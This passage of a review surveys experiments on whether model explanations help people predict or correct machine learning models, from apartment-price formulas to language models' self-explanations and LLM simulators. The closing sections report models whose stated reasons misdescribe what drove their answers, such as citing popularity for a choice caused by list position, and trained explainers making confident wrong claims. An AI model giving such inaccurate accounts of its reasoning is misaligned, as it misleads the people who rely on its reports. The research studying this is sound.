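Chen and colleagues' proof explains why seeing a model's workings need not help people spot its errors, but not why it should make them worse at it. The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, accidentally produced a clue. It was designed to use another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice. A person first guesses the price alone (u₁), then sees the model's prediction (m) and guesses again (u₂). The weight of advice is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.4.

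In a small trial run, people gave their first guess for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those with the clear two-feature model soon made first guesses unusually close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the multipliers and begun to price apartments with them. This is a sign of real learning, but it spoiled the measure, which requires first guesses that the model has not influenced. The researchers therefore collected first guesses for all twelve apartments before mentioning a model.

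With this design, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Describing the black box as a "human expert" made no significant difference either. Surprisingly, people shown a clear model now corrected the model's mistakes on apartments 11 and 12 about as well as everyone else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first was information overload. People who saw the multipliers on the screen may not have noticed the odd layout, whereas people who had already priced the apartment themselves had looked at it carefully. The second was anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number in view. In the first two experiments, people guessed the sale price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. For the unusual apartments, people who guessed the model's prediction well were looking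 at a higher number.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, was designed to separate these explanations. Nobody had to predict the model, so there was no such guess to act as an anchor. For half the participants, a red notice said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. Apartment 12 appeared again, along with an even stranger invention that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Average guesses at the sale prices were:

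| Display | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no notice | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no notice | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with notice | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with notice | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the notice, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices when they could see the formula (p < 0.001 for both apartments). Anchoring on a simulated prediction can't fully explain this, because nobody had made one. With the notice, the remaining differences between the clear and black-box models were not significant, as one would expect if the formula had been distracting people from the layout.

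The evidence for overload is still indirect. The clear two-feature display adds only three numbers to the screen, which is little extra information. If the amount of information were the problem, eight multipliers should have hurt performance more than two, but the first experiment found no significant effect of the number of features on how well people corrected apartment 12. Another possibility is that a visible calculation makes a price look justified. The notice would also work in that case, because it is close to an instruction to doubt the price. The researchers didn't record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, either of which could help distinguish the two explanations.

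### Limits of the apartment experiments

All the evidence on correcting mistakes comes from three apartments that had too many bathrooms for one bedroom. A different kind of mistake might be easier to notice when people can see the formula. For example, if a model raised the price for every extra mile from the subway, people would see the error at once from the sign of the multiplier.

The participants were laypeople recruited online, who spent a short session with one linear model. They were paid a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to do the arithmetic or think hard about a strange apartment. Estate agents with money at stake might behave differently. The researchers used the formula to find the model's weakness, noticing the large multiplier for bathrooms and designing apartment 12 around it. People with time, expertise and a reason to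 look for faults can use a visible formula to find the same mistakes that it seems to have made the participants less likely to notice.

Some details of the models may also have mattered. The eight-feature formula subtracted money for each additional room. This makes statistical sense because the room count overlaps with the bedroom and bathroom counts, but it may have looked like an error. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it didn't use, and nobody told them that using those facts would barely improve its accuracy. The measure of correction shows only that people moved away from a bad price, not whether they knew why the model had gone wrong.

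### How the length and complexity of a rule affect people

Eight multipliers were harder to use than two, but the apartment experiments do not show which kinds of complexity cause the most difficulty. Two related studies from Harvard and Google Brain varied the complexity of written rules more systematically. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had 600 participants, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had 900. In both, participants read rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system and described which foods or medicines suited a particular alien. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and wrote the rules themselves to control their form.

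A rule might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and then list the foods that suit the alien on a windy weekend. Narayanan and colleagues tested only verification, in which people saw the rule, the facts about the alien and a recommended meal, and said whether the meal fit the rule. Lage and colleagues added two tasks. In simulation, people chose a suitable meal themselves. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, and people said whether this affected the alien's satisfaction with the meal.

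In the 2018 study, each extra line in a rule added three to four seconds to the time people needed. Each new concept, such as "windy", added about five seconds with medicines and eight with food. In the 2019 study, a new concept added about six seconds, but an extra line added only about one. Repeating the same terms in several lines made less difference in both studies. The effect of a new concept was therefore more consistent across the two studies than the effect of length.

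Narayanan and colleagues found that people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written into the line where it was needed than when the concept was given a name. Lage and colleagues found a saving of 8 to 13 seconds. Both teams had expected names to be faster. A bank that defines a "reliable applicant" in one sentence and uses the term in the next may therefore slow its readers down, because they have to find and combine two lines. However, the rules in these studies were new for every question, so people couldn't become familiar with a term. A name might save time for a clerk who uses it every day.

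More complex rules had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect, and Narayanan and colleagues found only slight declines, mainly with longer rules. One reason is that both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer over harder rules. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy fell sharply. Another reason is that the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the first study and 367 of the 900 in the second. Because the remaining participants could already follow such rules, the results probably underestimate how many errors a complicated rule would cause among the general public.

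The type of question mattered more for accuracy than the complexity of the rule. People found counterfactual questions the hardest and usually took the longest to answer them. In the 2019 experiments on length, the odds of answering one correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a simulation question, even though a guesser would get half of the counterfactual questions right and far fewer of the simulation questions. Lage and colleagues think that people worked out what the rule implied for the original facts and then again for the changed ones. A low score on a counterfactual question may therefore reflect the extra steps rather than a poorer grasp of the rule.

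People also rated simpler rules as easier to use, and their ratings broadly followed their response times. Verheyden and colleagues found only a weak correlation between perceived understanding and test scores, so ratings did better here, but these participants were rating how hard a rule was to use just after using it. Lage and colleagues also point out that participants were paid per task, so they earned more per hour with rules that took less time.

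Verification in these studies is a different skill from catching the model's mistake in the apartment experiments. The rule defined the alien's preferences, so it could not be wrong. Someone could correctly verify that the apartment formula gives $1,516,000 and still not notice that this is an unreasonable price for a one-bedroom apartment.

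## Film reviews, incomes and what an explanation adds to prediction

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed forward and counterfactual simulation as inexpensive tests that laypeople could take when researchers cannot easily recruit the experts who would use a system. In their version of forward simulation, the person sees an explanation while predicting the model's output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output, rather than predicting the output for a changed case. For example, the person might say that Ana would have to raise her income to 45,000 or cut her repayments.

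The forward task is flawed if the explanation covers the same case the person has to predict, because many explanations reveal the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out this problem with LIME, which lists the words that counted most and adds up their weights. For one film review, their LIME display showed a baseline of 0.54, weights that summed to −0.13, and a total of 0.41. Anyone who knows that a total below 0.5 means "negative" can give the model's answer without reading the review.

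Hiding the model's output does not solve the problem, because SHAP scores sum to that output by definition and a reader can add them up. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 examples with SHAP scores could predict the outputs almost perfectly. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them.

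### Two tests, each taken twice

Hase and Bansal wanted to measure only what an explanation adds. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and paid them $15 an hour to take the tests in person. Ten students returned for a second test with different data and a different type of explanation. After exclusions, the study had 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

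One neural network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81% of the time. Another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. In each test, a student saw one of five types of explanation:

- LIME gave five words or facts with their weights, and the total.
- Anchor gave a condition under which the model would almost always make the same prediction, such as the review containing the word "bittersweet".
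- The prototype method showed the most similar case from a small stored set, and the features that made it similar.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
- The composite combined all four.

The forward test had four phases:

1. Study 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's prediction.
2. Without looking back at the examples, predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
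3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the same new cases again.

The change in score between phases 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations.

In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, its true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original case. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the edits themselves, but Hase and Bansal generated them automatically to test more cases. They changed one to three facts in a personal record, or swapped up to five words in a review for related ones.

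Some of the edited reviews were odd. "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model had rated the original positive. According to LIME, "funny" and "moment" counted towards that rating and "sucks" counted against it. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so a reader could work out that the prediction would stay the same. Five of six answers were right with LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six without an explanation.

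On a harder item, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but switched to negative when the edited sentence called the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor gives a condition that is enough to produce an output, which does not tell a reader what would change that output. Here the condition was the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

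### The four controls

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls in tests of this type. One was to keep explained cases separate from test cases. In the forward test, the explanations covered only the 16 study examples, and in the counterfactual test they covered only the original versions.

The second was a no-explanation baseline. The average in the forward test was already about 70% before anyone saw an explanation.

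The third control was to balance the cases by whether the model was right. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and a person knows nothing about it but can always tell the true answer. If she gives the true answer every time, her score as a predictor of the model depends entirely on the choice of cases:

| 100 test cases | Model right | Model wrong | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 90 | 10 | 90% |
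| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50% |

She appears to understand the model very well on the random cases but does no better than chance on the balanced ones. Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test this way and told students about it. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the model's prediction, so someone who always answered "no change" would also score 50%.

A balanced test no longer measures how well someone would predict the model in ordinary use. Suppose a student predicts 80% of the film model's correct outputs and 40% of its errors. She scores 60% on a balanced test, but would score about 72% on ordinary reviews, where the model is right 81% of the time.

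Finally, students had to answer every question. If people can skip cases, a narrow explanation looks better than it is. Someone who knows only that a missed payment leads to refusal could answer for the few applicants who missed one, skip everyone else and get a perfect score.

### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal reported the results by dataset and again by type of test. The top row gives the average score before explanations, and the other rows give the change in percentage points:

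| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant. LIME added 11.25 points on incomes (p = .014), with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. The prototype method added 9.53 points on counterfactual tests (p = .032), with an interval from about 1 to 18. The intervals for the other 18 changes extended roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed a five-point benefit from many of these explanations.

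Even the two significant results are weak evidence. If no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons at the 5% level would still produce one significant result on average. They would produce two or more about a quarter of the time if they were independent, but they aren't, because each response counts once under its dataset and once under its test. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would require p < .0025, which neither result meets. The 39 tests also covered ten combinations of explanation and dataset, so each estimate by dataset depends on only about four tests.

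All five explanations raised scores on the counterfactual test, by six points on average, while the average change on the forward test was close to zero. One possible reason is that students had the explanation in front of them in the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was hard. Another is practice, because the round with explanations always came second and used the same questions, and no control group repeated them without explanations.

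Students also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations in both datasets but had no clear effect on scores.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a smaller study of film reviews, also found no clear benefit. In it, 30 crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted a model's output for 20 new ones. The group shown LIME explanations got 68% right, the group shown explanations based on the model's attention weights got 69%, and the group shown explanations that highlighted random words got 75%. With about ten people in each group, the last group's higher score may well be due to chance.

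### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised Hase and Bansal for always testing explanations second and for showing students the true answers, which could bias their predictions of the model. Colin and Fel's team ran experiments on images in which each person saw only one type of explanation and no true answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening.

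Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times. The five study images stayed available during the test, so people did not have to memorise them. While studying, six groups saw heatmaps made by different methods, and one group saw no heatmap. Another group saw placebo heatmaps, which highlighted whatever would naturally catch the eye and had nothing to do with the model.

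The average scores for some of the groups were:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

The model that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, made this reliance easy to see and raised people's scores by about 20 points (p < .001). The researchers balanced the images by whether the model was right, so people could not do well just by recognising wolves. This result is much stronger evidence than any of Hase and Bansal's that an explanation can help people predict a model.

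The leaf model relied on fine details such as veins and edges, and Saliency, which highlights individual pixels, was among the most useful methods. This result is harder to interpret because Colin and colleagues did not balance the number of leaves the model classified correctly and incorrectly. People may have learned from the heatmaps to tell the two families apart, which would also help them predict an accurate model's answers.

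For the foxes, no heatmap method worked better than showing no heatmap. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but if it highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still has to work out what about the ears matters. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Standard computed measures of how faithfully a heatmap reflects the model did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

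### Asking questions or reading a report

Students in Hase and Bansal's study could not choose what to have explained. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether choosing helps. They used a simplified version of the same income data and recruited 200 people online. Half could click on questions in a chat window, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one fact changed. The other half got all the answers at once in a report.

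Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people. They then studied ten explained cases, predicting a slightly changed case after each one. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people. The dialogue group did better on this final test (p = .004). Based on the reported statistics, a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in perceived understanding, confidence or predictions during the lesson.

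The design leaves some doubt about what the dialogue group learned. Mindlin and colleagues scored the first test against people's real incomes and the last against the model's predictions, so the two scores measure different abilities. Because they also did not balance the cases by whether the model was right, better guesses about income could have raised the final score. Only 107 participants remained in the analysis, partly because the researchers excluded people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", an invented attribute that had no effect on the model. Some of these people may have paid attention but misunderstood the explanations, and removing them could distort the comparison.

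Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found no such advantage in a preliminary study of 42 people. Participants used a flawed model to predict bicycle rentals, with help from either a language model they could question freely or a fixed set of questions and answers. On later questions about the flawed model's behaviour, the language model group got 50% right and the other group 47%. The groups also did about equally well at identifying where the flawed model went wrong and at predicting rentals. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The fixed answers also explained how to read charts that both groups could see, and such a guide may be easier to use than a report containing every explanation at once.

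### Editing the input and replacing the participants

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, returned to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original idea of asking people what would change a model's output. Their 173 participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to try to change the model's answer, seeing its confidence change as they typed. After every two practice reviews, they got a test review without explanations, so they had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

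No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's answers, but one helped them much more than the others to edit reviews so that the answer changed. It used a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. People saw the 20 words that the simple model associated most strongly with each class, and influential words were highlighted in each review. In the test, these people changed the complex model's answer for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations. Their guesses were no better, at 56% correct compared with 57%. A person can change an answer by knowing just a few words that affect it, but predicting the answer requires weighing everything in the review.

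Other researchers have made these tests cheaper by replacing the human participants with language models, called LLM simulators. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model studies examples with or without explanations and then predicts another model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such simulators can do well without using the explanations. On several balanced datasets, they scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. Even a simulator that matches all of the model's correct outputs has to match at least 20 of every 50 errors to score 70% on a balanced test, so these simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the model. Balancing therefore does not prevent every shortcut. A person who misreads the same sarcastic reviews as the model would also score above 50%.

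Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1" allowed a useless explanation, which only revealed which class each label stood for, to score higher than every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a check, and using tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve by itself. They tested fairly small language models, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

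Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model to predict how other models would answer questions about a passage. Telling the predictor which sentence had most influenced an earlier answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares predictions made before and after seeing an explanation. It tests language models' own explanations of their answers, and both people and language models make the predictions.

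## Predicting a language model's answers from its own explanations

Someone looking at a heatmap has to work out what the model will do with the next image. When a language model explains its own answer, it often states a general principle that readers can use to predict its answers to other questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations.

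In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

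### Precision and generality

In Chen and colleagues' test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write follow-up questions that the explanation should help a reader to predict. For each one, the reader either infers what the model will answer or marks the question as unpredictable. Precision is the share of predictable follow-ups on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. If C* is the set of predictable follow-ups, h(x′) the reader's inference for follow-up x′ and o(x′) the model's answer, then

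precision = (number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C*|

Suppose someone asks a model whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. It answers no and explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The question, the explanation and the last follow-up below come from the paper, and the rest is invented for illustration.

| Follow-up | Reader's inference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
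| Would a human outlive a monkey? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a monkey outlive a hamster? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a monkey outlive a mayfly? | Yes | Yes |
| Do monkeys usually reach 50? | No | Yes |
| Can turtles outlive sharks? | Cannot tell | Yes |

The reader is right on three of the four predictable questions, so precision is 75%. The people who took the test disagreed about the turtle question. Some thought the explanation implied a method, comparing lifespans, that they could apply to turtles and sharks. Others objected that it didn't give either animal's lifespan. Chen and colleagues therefore told readers to predict an answer only if the explanation logically implied one. Readers could fill gaps with common sense, such as the fact that hamsters die young, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant.

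Generality measures how varied the predictable follow-ups are, so an explanation that helps only with near-copies of the original question has low generality. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these follow-ups. One of the paper's three similarity measures ignores words such as "would" and "a", then divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The first two questions in the table contain four distinct words ("outlive", "monkey", "human" and "hamster") and share the first two, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

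The readers were crowdworkers who had answered at least nine of eleven qualifying questions correctly, and three of them judged each follow-up. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several steps of reasoning. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards made no clear difference. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

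The scores are also hard to interpret because nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. A reader who knows only that the model answered "no" to the monkey question can predict that it will answer "yes" when the question is reversed. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. The measure can therefore detect a very bad explanation, but it doesn't show how much a normal one adds.

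Readers could also skip questions, which Hase and Bansal did not allow. About 59% of the follow-ups on StrategyQA counted as predictable. Generality only partly compensates for the skipped questions, because it measures how varied the predictable questions are, not how many there are.

The most durable result is that more convincing explanations were hardly more precise. Other people rated each explanation for factual accuracy and logical coherence, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Raters agreed with one another much more (0.38), so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do nothing to make its answers easier to predict.

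### What 28 volunteers could predict

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, supplied the missing baseline in January 2026. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes/no question from StrategyQA with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they saw the same items with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each time, they had to choose yes or no, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason.

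The study used 50 starter questions, each with seven follow-ups. Three language models each wrote one follow-up freely, and the other four follow-ups came from fixed recipes, such as replacing a key word or changing a condition that the original question took for granted. One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. One of its follow-ups was the same question, but with the Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

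With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Each phase had 700 judgements, so the gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it, but the published figures are enough for a rough one. If the two phases were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

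The 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from about −3 to +7 points, so by this calculation the gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A study with separate samples would need about 9,200 judgements in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

The phases were not independent, though, because the second repeated the items of the first. A paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong, and its statistic is roughly

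z = (changes to right − changes to wrong) / √(all changes)

With a net gain of 14, z reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 only if about 50 or fewer of the 700 answers changed. If 100 changed, with 57 improving and 43 getting worse, z would be 1.4 and p about 0.16. The paper does not give the number of changes. The 700 answers also came from only 28 people and 50 starter questions. Answers from the same person or about the same question tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than in either calculation.

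Even a reliable gain could come from practice, because the phase with explanations always came second, as in Hase and Bansal's study.

Hong and Roth write in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". For humans, this claim is too strong. The body of the paper describes "modest and uneven improvements", which is closer, though even a modest improvement is unproven. Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, by over a full point on a five-point scale. Part of that rise may come from the instructions, which encouraged participants to quote the explanation as grounds for their prediction. But if the explanations did make people that much more confident while more than a third of their predictions were still wrong, the explanations could do harm in practice.

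### How the choice of follow-up changes the result

The seven types of follow-up differed far more from one another than the two phases did. Each row below covers 100 judgements per phase.

| Type of follow-up | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity changed | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Word replaced | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
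| Context added | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…" | 76% | 82% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | Free | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Free | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Free | 46% | 47% |
| Condition changed | The modified Oscars | 36% | 40% |

A study's conclusion would depend on the type of question it used, because people would seem to predict GPT-4 well when a quantity was changed but not at all when a condition was changed. The largest gain from explanations was six points, on the questions with added context, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way because each phase had 100 judgements.

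The score of 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone guessing on 100 questions would do that badly only about once in 300 attempts. People apparently had firm but wrong expectations about how GPT-4 would treat a changed condition. GPT-4's explanations didn't correct those expectations, perhaps because an explanation of why Oscars make poor bowling pins need not cover Oscars rebuilt as pins.

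Participants' written reasons help explain the other results in the table. When a follow-up closely resembled the starter question, many participants predicted the same answer again, and the explanation added little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, but they could also distract. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a plausible detail led someone away from a correct first guess.

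Hong and Roth suggest that a test is more informative when it uses follow-up questions on which explanations produce larger gains. That is reasonable for comparing two explanations, since questions that everyone gets right cannot show which is better. But selecting questions this way would exaggerate how much explanations help in general.

Follow-up questions can also depend on information missing from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise an item from Chen and colleagues' study. In this item, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

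Mayne and colleagues instead took pairs of similar cases from existing datasets, such as two heart patients whose records differ in at most two respects. The second case is therefore realistic and close to the first, so an explanation of the first diagnosis should be relevant to the second. This method works for decisions based on a list of facts about a person, but is harder to apply to open questions like those in StrategyQA.

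### Language models in place of readers

Human tests of this kind take a lot of labour. Chen and colleagues wrote ten follow-ups for each StrategyQA explanation and had three people judge each one, or 30 judgements per explanation. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without explanations. Judging each item once would have taken 252,000 human judgements, so they used five LLMs as simulators instead of people.

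The idea of replacing human participants is older than capable language models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* introduced SimEvals in 2022, a method that trains a separate algorithm on each type of explanation and checks whether it learns to answer the question a user would face. If the algorithm fails, the explanation probably lacks the information needed to answer. People may still fail when the algorithm succeeds, because they cannot study a thousand labelled examples or add up scores exactly. An LLM simulator needs no such training and reads the explanation as text, so it seems more like a human reader.

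It is uncertain whether an LLM judge predicts a model's answers as a person would. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on StrategyQA almost as well as people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. But in Hong and Roth's human study, the LLM judge matched the participants' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

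Explanations raised the stronger LLM judge's score by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30, far more than they raised people's scores. Most of this difference arose because the judges could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised the stronger judge's score from 66% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 92% of the questions instead of 77%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%, which is close to the gain for people.

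A simulator may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues found that simulators could score above 70% from the class names alone. They also compared two methods' explanations of how a model recognises dentists' biographies. One listed words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", and the other listed words like "Ph.D." and "Professor", which the method had marked as counting against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 71.2% on the set of biographies that included dentists. On one set of film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the true answers almost perfectly whatever they had read. Explicitly instructing simulators to imitate the model generally lowered their scores.

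Hiding the class names does not solve the problem, because it rewards explanations that reveal them. If an explanation mentions teeth but never uses the word "dentist", the simulator can still infer which class means dentists and go back to classifying biographies by itself.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) block the shortcut differently, by keeping only follow-up questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer. A simulator that gives its own answer will then mispredict the model's. Researchers who tried this with people would have to hide how they chose the questions, because if there were only two options, a participant who knew could pick the one she thought was wrong.

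Hase and Potts used simulators' scores to train models to explain themselves better. In one test, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the simulator had to predict what the model would answer without the cue. Training improved the simulator's score by 35 points on this test, but by only two points on general follow-up questions. A model can learn to mention a professor's opinion without learning to explain its other answers informatively.

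In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on more varied material. Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of explanations based on such experiments, then asked them to explain new cases. Five simulators of different abilities predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

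Before training, the models' explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, many of them wrong. A weak simulator predicts poorly from the conversation alone, so even an unreliable explanation can improve its score. A strong one already predicts well, so a false claim can lower its score more. An explanation method tested on a single simulator could therefore look useful or harmful, depending on the simulator. Nobody has tested these explanations on people, who might respond like either the weak or the strong simulators.

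### What a good score shows

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable results for self-explanations. They measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33%. Explanations from all 18 models raised the simulators' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalization. The simulators saw both cases and the model's first answer whether or not they saw the explanation, so the comparison isolates what the explanation adds better than precision alone does.

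Mayne and colleagues treat such gains as evidence of faithfulness, meaning the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. But they also gave the simulators explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with another model's. In Hong and Roth's later study of questions about a passage, one model's step-by-step reasoning raised a simulator's accuracy by 24 points when the simulator predicted that model, and by about 18 points when it predicted other models. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the task, which any competent model could supply. The small additional gain from a model's own explanation is better evidence than the total gain that the explanation contains something particular to that model.

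A reader can predict a model's answers correctly from an explanation that gets the cause wrong. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. While the show was first, a reader who believed the stated reason would have correctly predicted that the model would choose it every time.

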